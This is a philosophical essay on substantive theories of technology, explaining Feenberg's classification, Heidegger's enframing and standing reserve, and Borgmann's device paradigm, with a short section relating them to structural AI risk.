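# Heidegger's Enframing, Borgmann's Device Paradigm and Structural AI Risk

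## What is a substantive theory of technology?

A substantive theory of technology holds that technology carries values of its own and reshapes the lives and ends of those who use it. The two most influential theories of this kind come from Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), a German philosopher whose main writings on the subject date from after the Second World War, and Albert Borgmann (1937–2023), who heard Heidegger lecture as a student. Both argued against the widespread view that technology is a neutral tool, which most people who hold it would not think of as a theory.

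### The common-sense view and a case against it

Instrumental theory holds that technology is a neutral means whose value depends on the ends people use it for. Andrew Feenberg's 2003 lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* gives the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" as a crude example. The same gun can serve a bank robber or a police officer, so on this view praise and blame belong to the person using it.

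"Neutral" covers more than this, however. In *Critical Theory of Technology*, Feenberg separates four claims that the word usually combines. A tool can serve any end. It works equally well under any political system, as a steam turbine does in communist and capitalist countries. It does so because it rests on causal truths, which hold everywhere. And the same standard, efficiency, measures its worth everywhere. Anyone who accepts all four claims will see other values mainly as a drag on performance. A society may refuse a technology on moral or religious grounds, as some believers refuse contraception, but it loses efficiency by doing so. On this view, such values can limit the use of technology but have no part in shaping it.

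Feenberg, like Borgmann, uses fast food as an example against this picture. On the instrumental view, a dinner cooked at home and a burger from a counter are two means to the same end, a nourishing meal. The burger is quicker, so judged by efficiency, the change to fast food can hardly fail to look like progress. That comparison leaves out the family sitting down together each evening. Feenberg does not claim that fast food caused the decline of the traditional family, only that the two are connected in a way that matters. An instrumentalist may answer that the burger feeds people without needless social complications. But anyone who gives that answer is already assuming that people eat to take in calories and that the shared meal is an extra, which is what is in dispute.

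An instrumentalist can reasonably reply that the lost dinner may be a side effect, a real loss that a sensible household weighs against the time saved, and that admitting this does not mean giving up neutrality. Instrumental theory has more difficulty with changes in how people weigh the two. If people who grow up on quick meals come to regard dinner as refuelling, the means has changed the end by which they were supposed to judge it. Whether and how often this happens is an empirical question. Feenberg's example illustrates such a change but is not evidence of how common it is.

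### Feenberg's two questions

To bring out what is at stake, Feenberg compares money with religion. Money seems to fit into any way of life, since a monk and a gambler can both spend it. A religion does not: to take one up is to prefer a certain way of living and to rule out others. Instrumental theorists think of technology as something like money. For substantive theorists it resembles religion, with the difference that nobody has to believe in it for it to take hold. (Feenberg adds that money may be a poor example of neutrality, given what happens to people who organise their whole lives around it.)

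He then sorts theories of technology by their answers to two questions. One is whether technology is value-free or has values built in. Devices may have values in the way banknotes do, through their place in a society. A physicist could not find what makes a 1000-yen note money by examining it, so failing to find a purpose among a device's parts does not show that the device is value-free.

The other question is whether people control technology. They do if they can decide the next step of its development according to their intentions. Technology is "autonomous" if that step is not really up to them, because invention follows its own laws and engineers and governments merely carry them out. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four positions.

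| | People can control technology | Technology follows its own logic |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Instrumental theory: a set of tools for whatever ends people choose | Determinism: technical advance drives history and serves universal human needs |
| **Technology is value-laden** | Critical theory: people can choose between designs that embody different values | Substantive theory: means and ends form one system, which spreads and remakes society |

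The determinists Feenberg has in mind are optimists, above all Marx and the modernization theorists after 1945. They thought technology grew out of human nature (the car extends the feet, the computer the brain) and carried every society in the same good direction. Substantive theorists often agree that technology has its own momentum, but they do not assume that it serves human needs, so they see that momentum as a threat. The French writer Jacques Ellul, who called technique "autonomous", is the usual example besides Heidegger.

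Critical theory is Feenberg's own position. He agrees with the substantive theorists that the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is wrong, because a country that arms its citizens is a different social world from one that disarms them, however responsibly each owner behaves. But legislators can choose between those two worlds, which is a higher-level choice than what to do with a gun. Feenberg wants citizens to make many more of these higher-level choices, about the design of technology as well as its use.

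History offers something of a test of these positions, though the result is not clear-cut. The Meiji government, which modernised Japan in the late nineteenth century, followed instrumental theory in importing Western machinery, confident that it would serve Japanese values. The machinery soon seemed to be eroding those values, and on Feenberg's account, Japanese intellectuals who tried in the 1940s to conceive a modernity of their own found no concrete alternative. He thinks the Soviet Union, which borrowed the same technology for communist ends, fared no better.

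He does not think this refutes instrumental theory. Its defenders can say that ordinary people, given the choice, preferred comfort to tradition, and that technology was the best tool for getting it. But a neutral tool should be able to serve many ways of life. If technology always brings the same one, instrumental and substantive theorists predict the same outcome and disagree only about whether to welcome it. Feenberg concludes instead that both governments had adopted an authoritarian way of organising production along with the machines, but two national histories cannot settle which reading is right.

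### Where Heidegger and Borgmann stand

Feenberg calls Heidegger the most famous of the substantive theorists, one who thinks modern technology turns everything, including people, into raw material. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, quotes Heidegger's statement that no group of statesmen, scientists or captains of industry can direct the course of history in the atomic age. Feenberg concludes that Heidegger is a fatalist, someone who thinks an outcome will come whatever people do. Thomson, a Heidegger scholar, accepts Feenberg's general scheme but disputes that conclusion.

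Heidegger thought that something underlying the machines, rather than the machines themselves, was beyond human control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, he saw technology's grip on modern society as a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that had been growing for almost 25 centuries. He even denied that he was offering a philosophy of technology.

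Borgmann is harder to classify as a substantive theorist. Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, groups him with Heidegger among those who give technology "a more than instrumental, a substantive, content", and charges both with essentialism, the assumption that all modern technology shares one fixed nature. Yet according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)*, Borgmann rejected determinism throughout his work because he believed that people could reform technology, individually and together, and reform requires real choices. He also rejected instrumental theory, though with more sympathy. He thought it was true enough of any single device, since nobody could object to switching on the television to follow a hurricane. But he argued that such case-by-case judgments never add up to a view of the whole, and that what matters about technology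 is the pattern its devices form in a life.

Feenberg took the distinction between instrumental and substantive theories from Borgmann's main book, *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), which presents both views and rejects them. Borgmann used "substantive" for a view close to determinism, so the word has two senses. In the narrow sense, it names the bottom right-hand box of the chart, where technology is value-laden and beyond control. In the broad sense, it covers anyone who thinks that technology brings values with it and changes the people who use it, whatever they think about control. Borgmann is a substantive theorist only in the broad sense. That sense is more useful for reading Heidegger and Borgmann together because it separates what technology does to people from whether they can do anything about it.

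Feenberg does not count Borgmann as an ally because they disagree about how much can change. Borgmann proposed a two-sector economy, with a growing craft sector alongside an automated core, and was content to leave the core's technology much as it was. Feenberg thinks this only draws a boundary around technology, when the task is to redesign it.

### The two thinkers

Heidegger came from Messkirch, a small town in south-west Germany, where his father was a cooper and church sexton. In *Martin Heidegger*, Wrathall traces the philosopher's thought partly to this background of craft and farm work, which is relevant to his examples of chalices and peasants' fields. *Being and Time* (1927), an inquiry into what it means for anything to be, established his reputation, and the following year he took a chair at the University of Freiburg.

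In April 1933, shortly after Hitler took power, the university elected Heidegger rector. He joined the Nazi Party on 1 May, and his office made him responsible for bringing the university into line with the party's aims. He resigned as rector a year later but remained a party member until the regime fell. His antisemitism is now well documented, and scholars dispute how far it and his party membership influenced his philosophy. Herbert Marcuse, a Jewish former student who had fled Germany and who later taught Feenberg, asked him to renounce Nazism publicly. Heidegger refused, and, as Thomson recounts, the two broke for good in 1948. Heidegger's politics affect his theory of technology in at least one way. Thomson defends him against the charge of fatalism, but concedes that his dim view of democracy probably left no room for democratic control of technology.

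After the war the French military government barred Heidegger from teaching, a ban that lasted, by Wrathall's account, until 1949. His best-known writing on technology began outside the university, with four lectures titled "Insight Into That Which Is". He gave them to the Club of Bremen on 1 December 1949 and repeated them at Baden-Baden the following March, according to *Constellating Technology*, a study of one of the four. One lecture was on enframing, his name for the modern way in which things show up as resources to be ordered and used. He reworked that lecture into "The Question Concerning Technology", which he delivered in Munich in 1953 and published in 1954. Most later discussion starts from that text.

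Borgmann grew up in Freiburg and attended Heidegger's lectures there in 1957 before leaving for the University of Texas, according to the University of Montana's *Albert Borgmann*. He took a master's degree in German literature in Illinois and in 1964 a doctorate in Munich, where his supervisor, Max Müller, was one of Heidegger's Catholic followers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him crediting Heidegger with showing him "the problem that needed attention". He taught at the University of Montana in Missoula from 1970 until he retired in 2020, and died there on 7 May 2023. He wrote about stoves, television and dinner, while Heidegger wrote about the history of Being. He was also active in state and local politics.

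### The bearing on AI

Neither Heidegger nor Borgmann built his theory around artificial intelligence, but others now apply their theories to it. Thomson's *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on Heidegger to ask how technology is transforming people and what, if anything, they should do about it. The old dispute over whether technology is neutral has a direct counterpart in debates about AI risk. If AI is a neutral tool, its harms should come from either misuse or malfunction. Some people who worry about AI think this leaves out structural risk, the risk of harm from how AI and social incentives shape each other, even when nobody is malicious and nothing malfunctions. For example, every firm in an industry might hand its decisions to software because its rivals have done so. After some years, nobody in the industry might be able to make decisions,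 even though no one meant harm and the software worked as its makers intended.

A substantive theorist will not find that story strange, which is one reason to turn to Heidegger and Borgmann. Do their theories support the claim that AI can do grave harm without misuse or malfunction, or do they make that claim harder to test and act on?

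## What does Heidegger mean by enframing and standing reserve?

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, his 1953 Munich lecture, Heidegger grants that technology is a means to human ends, but argues that this definition alone is not enough to understand it. He wants people to have what he calls a free relationship to technology. He thinks they cannot reach one by embracing machines or by cursing them, and that they are worst off when they regard technology as neutral, because then they see nothing to ask about.

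The lecture is difficult, partly because Heidegger so often argues by tracing German and Greek words back to older meanings. Still, his argument moves in order from means to causes, then to making, and finally to what is new about modern technology. Readers can check some of these steps without sharing his views, but others rest on an etymology or a line of verse.

### The correct and the true

Heidegger starts from two familiar answers to the question of what technology is, that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. The answers belong together because people set ends and find the means to them. He calls this the instrumental definition and says nobody could deny that it is correct. It covers modern technology, such as a radar station or a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine, as well as older technology, such as a weather vane or a sawmill in a Black Forest valley. It also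 explains why people who worry about technology so often talk of mastering it. If technology is a means, everything depends on handling it properly, and mastering it becomes more urgent the more it seems to slip out of control.

For Heidegger, a correct statement picks out something that is really there. *Im-position* explains that in an earlier essay on truth, he linked this kind of correctness to the medieval definition of truth as agreement between a thing and someone's understanding of it. He uses the word "true" more strictly, only for an insight that uncovers what the thing essentially is. To use an example that is not his, it is correct that a wedding ring is a small band of metal, but a person who knew only that would not know what a wedding ring is.

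The distinction is reasonable, but it does not by itself show that the instrumental definition is like the description of the ring. Heidegger has to show that the definition misses something essential about technology.

### The silver chalice

Heidegger begins with the idea of a means. A means is whatever brings something about, so we have to understand causes to understand what a means is. Philosophers since Aristotle have counted four causes, which Heidegger illustrates with a silver chalice made for a religious rite. The silver is the material cause, the chalice's shape is the formal cause, the rite is the final cause, and the silversmith is the efficient cause.

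Heidegger thinks modern people have reduced all causes to the efficient cause, so that "cause" now means whatever produces an effect. He claims that the Greeks instead used *aition* for that to which something else is indebted. A silver chalice is indebted to the silver, to the shape that makes it a chalice rather than a brooch, and most of all to the rite, which settles in advance what sort of vessel it will be. The silversmith considers these three and gathers them together, and so begins to bring the chalice into view. In *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology*, Feenberg compares this to Michelangelo's supposed remark that he made his statue of David by cutting away everything that was not David.

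All four causes let something appear that was not there before. Heidegger calls this *poiesis*, a Greek word he renders as "bringing-forth". He cites a sentence in Plato's *Symposium* that applies the word to any passage from absence into presence. A blossom brings itself forth by opening, while a chalice needs a craftsman to bring it forth. Whatever comes forth also comes out of concealment, so every bringing-forth is a revealing, his term for how things show up as what they are in a given age. He adds that the Greeks counted *techne*, the root of "technology", among the words for knowing. Aristotle treats it in the *Nicomachean Ethics* as a way of disclosing things that do not produce themselves, such as houses and ships. A shipbuilder has the finished ship in view before starting work and uses that to decide how to build it. On this account, craft is essentially seeing what is to be made,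 and the use of tools follows from that. Heidegger concludes that technology is a way of revealing.

Heidegger's move from means to causes is sound enough, but his history of the word "cause" is shakier. He states flatly that Aristotle had neither the notion of an efficient cause nor a word for it. Yet Aristotle's causes include the source from which a change begins, and Heidegger's silversmith, with whom the making begins, is close to that. His narrower claim is that the Greeks did not understand such a source as producing an effect, but he does not argue for this from Aristotle's text. Even a reader who grants it may wonder why Greek usage should decide what technology is now.

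The conclusion does not really depend on the Greek, however. To make anything, a person must already take the material and the product to be something in particular, for example the silver as fit for a vessel and the vessel as fit for a rite. Making therefore depends on how things show up for the maker. This claim is modest and persuasive, but it is not yet a criticism of modern technology. Heidegger himself raises the objection that the account may suit a craftsman but not machines that depend on exact physics. He replies that modern technology is also a way of revealing, but of a different kind. The chalice example cannot establish that difference, so he has to rely on the examples that follow.

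### The Rhine, the bridge and the windmill

Heidegger calls the modern kind of revealing *Herausfordern*, which means to provoke or to demand. His translator renders it as "challenging". It demands of nature "that it supply energy that can be extracted and stored as such". An old windmill does not, since its sails turn when the wind blows and the miller does not extract energy from the air to store it. A peasant who sows grain entrusts the seed to the soil and watches over its growth, but Heidegger says agriculture has since become a mechanised food industry. In 1949 he had gone on to liken it to the gas chambers, a remark that many readers cannot forgive.

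In Heidegger's example of mining, a tract of land now shows up as a coalfield. The coal lies ready to deliver the sun's warmth stored in it, rather than simply being there. The warmth makes steam, and the steam's pressure turns the wheels that keep a factory running. Each step is there to supply the next, and the aim throughout is the greatest yield at the least expense.

Heidegger's fullest example of this pattern is the hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant sets the river to supply pressure, which turns turbines that drive the machines generating electricity. A power station and its network of cables then send the electricity over long distances to wherever someone wants it. Heidegger lists the operations people perform on the energy as unlocking, transforming, storing, distributing and switching about. An engineer could describe each of these correctly, but Heidegger is asking what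 the river becomes for people who treat it this way.

The old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for hundreds of years. Its builders had to work with the river as they found it, and the river remained what it was. Heidegger thinks the hydroelectric plant reverses this relation, because engineers have dammed the river up into the plant rather than built the plant into the river. What the Rhine is there depends on what the power station needs, so it is a supplier of water power. To show how strange this is, he contrasts it with the Rhine of "The Rhine", a hymn by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin (1770–1843). He grants that the Rhine may still be a river in a landscape, but only as something on call for inspection by tour groups that the holiday industry has sent there. Sanderson, in *Martin Heidegger on Technology*, makes a similar point about trees in a state park. People who defend the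 trees because visitors enjoy them have replaced one use, timber, with another, leisure.

Heidegger's contrast between the bridge and the power plant is vivid but uneven, because the two do different jobs. An old water mill would be a fairer comparison, but he mentions the Black Forest sawmill only to say that it is primitive beside the plant, and he never asks whether it challenges its stream. Millers often dammed streams and kept water in ponds so that they could grind when they liked, so storage cannot be what separates old technology from new. Wind turbines are modern, yet they store nothing on their own and have to wait for the wind just as windmills do. Unlike a windmill, however, a turbine feeds a grid in which it is one interchangeable supplier among many.

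Being on call for a network therefore distinguishes the modern cases better than storing energy does. It fits the coal, the river and the turbine, but not the windmill. However, being on call is a matter of degree, since a mill pond is also on call to some extent, and a medieval miller also sold flour into a market. Heidegger holds that modern technology is completely different from the older handwork and therefore new. His examples illustrate such a break, but they are equally compatible with a long, gradual change that eventually became very large.

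### The airliner and the forester

Heidegger calls whatever stands ready in this way standing reserve. The German word, *Bestand*, ordinarily means a stock or store, but he uses it more broadly for the way everything shows up once people approach it with the demand that it be available. He contrasts it with an object, in German *Gegenstand*, literally something that stands over against a person. An object has a standing of its own, apart from the person facing it, while standing reserve has only the standing that its place in the ordering gives it. This is why, as William Lovitt's notes to the translation of Heidegger put it, what matters is that one item can substitute for another.

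Heidegger counts even an airliner on the runway as standing reserve. He agrees that people can represent it as a large, solid object, but says that what it is then stays hidden. It stands on the taxi strip to make transport possible, so every one of its parts must be ready for take-off. To extend his example, if the aircraft fails its inspection, the airline sends another, and the passengers hardly care which one they board. Hegel defined the machine as an autonomous tool. Heidegger accepts this when the machine is compared with a craftsman's tools, but says that as standing reserve it has no autonomy, because its whole standing comes from the orders it is there to fill.

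Heidegger asks whether the people who give the orders also belong to the standing reserve, even more originally than nature does. He cites the way people already talked in the 1950s of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. His main example is a forester who measures cut wood and seems to make his rounds along the forest path just as his grandfather used to. Whether he knows it or not, the forester now answers to the lumber industry, which supplies cellulose to meet the need for paper. The paper goes to newspapers and illustrated magazines, which get the public to swallow what they print, so that a particular set of opinions becomes available on demand.

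Heidegger then adds that people never become *mere* standing reserve, because they take part in the ordering. Later in the lecture he warns that they may reach a point where they "will have to be taken as standing-reserve". These remarks are in tension, and the most likely way to reconcile them is to distinguish what people are from what they take themselves to be. People are never merely standing reserve, but they can come to treat others as if they were, and then see themselves the same way.

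An economist could describe the forester's situation without mentioning any kind of revealing. Heidegger himself says that profit-making in the lumber industry commands the man, which sounds like a social explanation. But Feenberg notes that Heidegger's critique is ontological rather than sociological, meaning that it concerns how things show up as real, not how institutions work. Feenberg contrasts him with Marcuse, who kept much of the analysis but explained the change in social terms. Heidegger's best answer to the economist is that a wish for profit would not turn a forest into a supply of cellulose unless people could already see it as a supply. That is plausible, but markets may have taught them to see it that way. We would have to look at forestry without private profit to tell the two explanations apart, and the lecture contains no such case.

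### Why enframing is nothing technological

Heidegger calls the modern way of revealing as a whole *Ge-stell*, or enframing. In ordinary German, a *Gestell* is a frame or rack, such as a bookrack, or a skeleton, and he admits that he is using the word in an unusual way. Its root verb, *stellen*, means to set or place, and also appears in the German words for ordering, representing and producing. The prefix *Ge-* can mark a collection, as in *Gebirg*, a mountain chain. Enframing thus gathers all the separate acts of ordering into one way of revealing and claims people for it, so that the real shows up to them as standing reserve.

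Heidegger says that the essence of technology is nothing technological. He compares it to what makes every tree a tree, which is not itself a tree that one could find among the others. Likewise, pistons, chassis and the work of assembling them belong to technology, but the way of revealing that calls for this work is not another piece of equipment.

The comparison soon breaks down, as Heidegger himself says. "Tree" is a general term that covers oaks and beeches, whereas a steam turbine and a radio transmitter are not two kinds of enframing. He wants "essence" to be understood more like a verb. When people speak of the essence of a state, they can mean how it governs, develops and decays, rather than a definition that fits every state. In the same sense, enframing is how technology prevails in an age. Sanderson calls it a worldview, which is a fair first approximation if it isn't taken to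 mean an opinion that some people hold and others reject. He adds that he means the way the world usually looks today, not a subjective mindset.

Enframing is not a machine, so it could have existed before modern machines did, and Heidegger claims that it did. He rejects the view that science came first and technology applied it, even though modern physics began in the seventeenth century and powered machinery only in the second half of the eighteenth. He argues that physics, even as pure theory, required nature from the start to appear as a system of forces that can be calculated in advance. Physicists then used experiments to test whether nature behaved as expected. The demand that nature be calculable and available was therefore already present in physics, which he calls the herald of enframing.

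This is one of the better arguments in the lecture. Heidegger claims that an attitude of ordering came before the machinery and helped to produce it, and historians of science can look for evidence for or against this. But he then makes the claim impossible for them to test. He concedes that the chronology is correct but says that it misses the truth, because what comes first in its essence shows itself to people only at the end. He attributes this principle to the Greek thinkers and gives no reason to accept it, and it would allow any late development to count as the hidden source of an earlier one.

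### Mastering objects and optimizing resources

The difference between an object and standing reserve raises a historical question, because people have long mastered nature, apparently without treating themselves as stock. Thomson answers by dividing what Heidegger calls the modern age into two overlapping epochs.

He calls the earlier one modern subjectivism and traces it to Descartes. It divides conscious subjects, who give things their value, from a world of objects that have no value of their own. Because the objects stand outside the subject, the subject sets out to know and control them. Thomson does not think this picture fits everyday experience, since a cyclist does not usually experience the bicycle as an external object. But it has had great influence, helping to bring about political freedoms and scientific discoveries as well as environmental damage.

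In late-modern enframing, people turn the same drive for control on themselves and become something to improve and manage. Thomson calls enframing "subjectivism squared". The division between subject and object dissolves, leaving only resources, including people, to be optimized. He describes the pressure this puts on everyone as an "optimization imperative", a drive to get the most for the least, which is close to Heidegger's phrase about maximum yield. A mine owner who wants to dominate a mountain belongs to the earlier epoch, while someone who tracks their own sleep to be more productive at work belongs to the later one, as does a firm that tracks it for them. The mining is at least done for the owner's sake, but it is much less clear who benefits from the sleep tracking, since being productive only makes a person available for more work.

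The distinction makes sense of Heidegger's odd claim in the 1953 lecture that people strut about as lords of the earth just when they are close to becoming standing reserve. In Thomson's terms, they still think of themselves as subjects mastering objects, although they are already part of what is being optimized. Heidegger also briefly describes the transition in the lecture, writing that people approach nature as an object of research until even the object disappears into standing reserve.

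Thomson's explanation of why this happened, however, draws mainly on what Heidegger said and wrote elsewhere. He argues that each age has a basic understanding of what it is for anything to exist, which philosophers put into words and which then spreads until it becomes common sense. For the late-modern age that philosopher is Nietzsche, whose doctrines of the will to power and eternal recurrence together present reality as forces that struggle with one another only to keep the struggle going. If that is what everything is, nothing has any worth beyond its use as material. Thomson also says that Heidegger, who had himself been a member of the Nazi party, first saw people becoming objects of planning and breeding in Nazi eugenics.

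Nietzsche does not appear in the 1953 lecture, and readers can find the two epochs useful without accepting that his philosophy explains the age. Thomson's evidence is largely a reading of philosophers, but a claim about what ordinary people have come to take for granted would need evidence about ordinary people.

### Destining

Heidegger thinks that enframing is older than the machines and that nobody started it. People do the ordering, and enframing does not happen somewhere beyond them, but they do not control how things show up in the first place. He says that reality has appeared in the light of Ideas since Plato's time, and that Plato did not bring this about but responded to what addressed itself to him.

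Heidegger calls enframing a destining (*Geschick*), a word he connects with *schicken*, to send, and *Geschichte*, history. A destining starts people on a way of revealing, as the older bringing-forth also did. He insists that it is not a fate that compels. People who pay attention to it become listeners, whom he contrasts with people who merely have to obey. Lovitt, in his introduction to *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays* (1977), the English collection that contains the lecture, likewise says that Heidegger is not a determinist, because people can respond to a destining freely. Thomson describes a double limit, in which humanity directly controls neither the development of technology nor its own wish to control it.

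Heidegger has a good argument that nobody started enframing. People think and choose among things that already make some kind of sense, so nobody can have chosen from scratch what sense things make. But it does not follow that enframing was *sent*. Nobody designed the German language either, and linguists explain its grammar by what generations of speakers did without intending the result. Heidegger writes that enframing challenges and banishes people and that destining sends them on their way. These verbs imply an agent that he has not argued for.

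His defenders can reply that he has no such agent in mind, and that "destining" means only that people inherit their way of seeing things. In that case the word doesn't explain why they inherited this one or why the older one gave way. Heidegger more or less admits this when he says that revealing allots itself to people "ever suddenly and inexplicably to all thinking". The lecture gives no causal account of what brought enframing about or what might end it.

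### The danger

Heidegger says the real threat from enframing has already affected people in their essence, and does not come in the first instance from potentially lethal machines. He thinks every way of revealing carries some danger, since people can misread what it shows them. If they understand everything in terms of cause and effect, for example, even God may shrink to the cause that theologians define. But he calls enframing "the supreme danger", and he describes that danger in two ways.

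One danger Heidegger sees is that people come to count as standing reserve themselves. As long as they face objects, they at least stand opposite something. When everything around them is standing reserve and they do nothing except order it, they are on the brink of being standing reserve too. Meanwhile they feel more powerful than ever. Wherever they look, they find things they have made or arranged, so they seem to meet only themselves. Heidegger thinks that people in fact nowhere meet themselves today, because they do not notice that enframing has made a claim on them.

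The other danger is that enframing drives out every other way of revealing. It conceals both the older bringing-forth and the fact that it is itself only one way of revealing. People come to see the world as resources without noticing that they could see it differently. Heidegger allows that they may keep learning more that is correct about nature, but he fears that what he calls the true will withdraw amid this correct knowledge. Sanderson gives the example of a forest, which a person might see as sacred or as a source of wood, and takes the fear to be that people will lose the ability to see it as sacred. Thomson describes a double forgetting, in which people lose their capacity to disclose the world in new ways and also forget that they have lost anything. He thinks that gene editing might one day make the loss permanent, a possibility Heidegger does not discuss in the lecture.

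Heidegger ranks this loss as worse than, say, a nuclear war, but he does not argue for the ranking. It follows from his view of what human beings are. If what makes them human is that things can show up for them in different ways, then losing that would end their humanity, while a war would kill people without changing what they are. Someone who thinks other things in human life are also worth protecting, such as health and freedom from pain, will not rank the dangers as he does, and the lecture contains no argument that would persuade them.

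Whether enframing really drives out everything else is a separate question. Plunkett (2024) identifies this totalizing character as a key problem that Heidegger finds in the modern world, but describes it as something Heidegger only purports to show. The lecture itself seems to count against it, since Heidegger can still tell the Rhine of Hölderlin's hymn from the Rhine of the power works and expects his audience to follow him. He also writes in some sentences that ordering already drives out every other possibility, and in others that it threatens to. Only the weaker claim is consistent with his having written the lecture, but it makes the danger a tendency and leaves open how far that tendency has gone.

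### The saving power and art

Heidegger then quotes two lines from Hölderlin: "But where danger is, grows / The saving power also." He reasons that if there is truth in these words, enframing cannot consist solely in blocking truth, and the saving power must have its roots in the essence of technology itself. This has no force for anyone who doubts the poem, and Heidegger's "if" shows that he knew it. His next argument is no stronger. It plays on two German verbs, *währen* (to endure) and *gewähren* (to grant), to conclude that only what is granted endures, so enframing too must be a kind of gift.

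The same pages contain a better argument that does not depend on the verse. The gravest part of the danger was that enframing hides the fact that it is a way of revealing at all. Someone who notices that enframing is one way in which things show up has already stepped a little outside it, because they can see that there could be others. They can also see that people are needed for anything to show up in any way, and Heidegger locates human dignity in this. So enframing threatens people, but understanding it can show them what it threatens. Thomson illustrates this reversal with a remark from late in Heidegger's life that compares enframing to a photographic negative. Enframing presents everything as endlessly changeable material with no nature of its own. Seen the other way round, the same changeability means that things can always show more of themselves than any one understanding captures.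 Thomson compares the switch to a change of gestalt, as when a drawing suddenly looks like something else.

If this is right, the saving power is a matter of understanding, and it promises rather little. Heidegger says that looking into the danger does not yet save anybody, but it lets people hope, and they can foster the saving power "here and now and in little things". (Elsewhere he recommends a practical stance called releasement, which means using devices while refusing them a hold over oneself.) He thinks human activity can never directly counter the danger, because people who set out to get technology under control are treating it as an instrument to master, and the will to master things is part of what he is criticising. This argument holds for attempts to master enframing itself. It is less convincing as an objection to a particular measure, such as a law against damming a particular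 river, and Heidegger does not discuss such measures.

Heidegger closes the lecture with art. He gave it in a series called "The Arts in the Technological Age", which the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts had arranged, according to Lovitt's preface to the English edition. The subject suited the occasion, but it also follows from his earlier discussion of *techne*, a word the Greeks used for the fine arts as well as for crafts. Art and technology are therefore related, as ways of revealing, but art is different enough to offer a place from which to confront technology. He has in mind what he thinks art once was in Greece, where it made the presence of the gods visible and gave people their sense of what mattered, rather than something to enjoy in a museum as one more sector of cultural life.

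Heidegger's account of making at least supports the kinship between art and technology, but he only hopes that art can do again what he says it did in Greece. He says no one can tell whether art will be granted this possibility. Thomson is more confident. He holds that the understanding of things that could replace enframing began to arrive more than two centuries ago with Hölderlin and continued in artists such as Van Gogh. A sceptic will point out that people built the power plants during those same two centuries.

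## What is Borgmann's device paradigm?

Heidegger hoped that people could foster the saving power in little things, but he did not explain what those things might be. Borgmann's theory is mostly about them. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, Borgmann argues that technology sets a pattern for people's lives, which he calls the device paradigm. Devices that deliver a good on demand replace things that need skill and attention. The pattern shows even when somebody switches on a stereo. People still get the good, but they do less to get it and have less reason to do so together.

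### Availability

People have long hoped that technology would free them from toil and enrich their lives. Borgmann (1984), in *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of the same book, calls this the promise of technology, though he admits the phrase is misleading because technology does not literally promise anything. He thinks the hope took the definite form of what he calls availability. A good is available when it is instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy.

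In Montana a century earlier, warmth met none of these conditions. Someone had to fell trees, saw and split the logs, haul and stack the wood, and then build a fire in the morning before anyone was warm. Some rooms and shops had no heat, nor did the sleighs and boardwalks. People could burn themselves or set fire to the house. Keeping the fire going took work, some skill and constant attention. With central heating, a person sets a thermostat and the whole house warms up.

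An instrumentalist can accept all of this. On the usual view of progress, the wood stove gave way to a coal furnace and then a gas one, each a better means to the same end. Borgmann accepts this sequence of inventions but thinks the account leaves out something people lost when they gave up the stove. He explains the loss by distinguishing things from devices.

### The stove and the furnace

Borgmann uses "thing" in a narrow sense, for an object that is inseparable from its surroundings, which he calls its world, and from people's engagement with it. Engagement means taking part with one's body and skill, usually alongside other people. A thing therefore always provides more than one good.

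A wood stove provided warmth, but it also gave the house a centre where the family worked and rested. The mother built the fire, the father cut the firewood and the children kept the firebox full, and these jobs defined each person's place in the household. The stove was cold in the morning, and the day began as its warmth spread. The family knew the seasons through the threat of cold, the smell of wood smoke, and the labour of sawing and carrying wood. Adults taught skills to children, and everyone had a daily task to keep up.

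Borgmann values skill for its results, but also because he thinks it sharpens the senses and forms a person's character. Nobody can master many skills, so people come to know the rest of their world through neighbours with different skills, by using what they make and watching them work.

A central heating system provides only warmth, and it does this better than a stove because the heat is even and reaches every room. But nobody has to light it in the morning, the children have no firebox to fill, and the family has no particular reason to sit in the same room. Somebody still has to get the fuel, but that is now a stranger at a gas field.

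Borgmann concedes that people often felt the extra work as a burden. He does not ask whether they shared it fairly, and a mother who got up in a freezing house every day might have given up that part of her role without regret. He claims that the stove bound several goods together and that the furnace provides only one of them. This claim does not depend on the mother having enjoyed the work, or on families with stoves having been happier. A family that wants the other goods must now get them some other way, and nothing in the new arrangement prompts it to do so.

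### Machinery and commodity

Borgmann divides a device into two parts. The commodity is what the device is there for, such as warmth from a furnace, transport from a car or a meal from a frozen packet. The machinery is the means of producing it. Over time, the commodity stays much the same, while engineers can change the machinery radically to make the commodity more available.

Borgmann's example is the watch. One watch has a spring, a balance wheel and hands, while another runs on electricity, keeps time with a quartz crystal and displays digits. Their mechanisms have almost nothing in common, yet anyone would understand an offer to swap one for the other. This makes devices unusual, because means and ends are hard to separate in most of what people do. Two friends playing a duet, for example, are not using their instruments as a dispensable way to produce sound.

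People also tend to know less and less about the machinery, which shrinks or disappears behind a wall. Borgmann argues that machinery people have to notice is machinery they have to feed, clean or watch, so if they want to be rid of those burdens, engineers have to get the machinery out of their way. His example is television. The first sets were bulky boxes with small, fuzzy pictures. Transistors replaced tubes and silicon chips replaced transistors, but viewers experienced each radical change only as a better picture. Borgmann thought this development would end in a set the size of a matchbox with a picture as large as anyone liked.

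Before furnaces, a rich household could avoid the work of tending a stove by employing servants, but Borgmann points out that a feudal lord still had to deal with his servants' moods, illnesses and disobedience. A furnace frees its owner from dealing with other people as well as from the work. Borgmann calls this social anonymity. A related change, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from his later work, is the loss of symmetry between making and using things. A blacksmith needed strength and skill to make an axe, and a woodsman needed them to use it, whereas a microwave oven takes great expertise to make but almost none to use.

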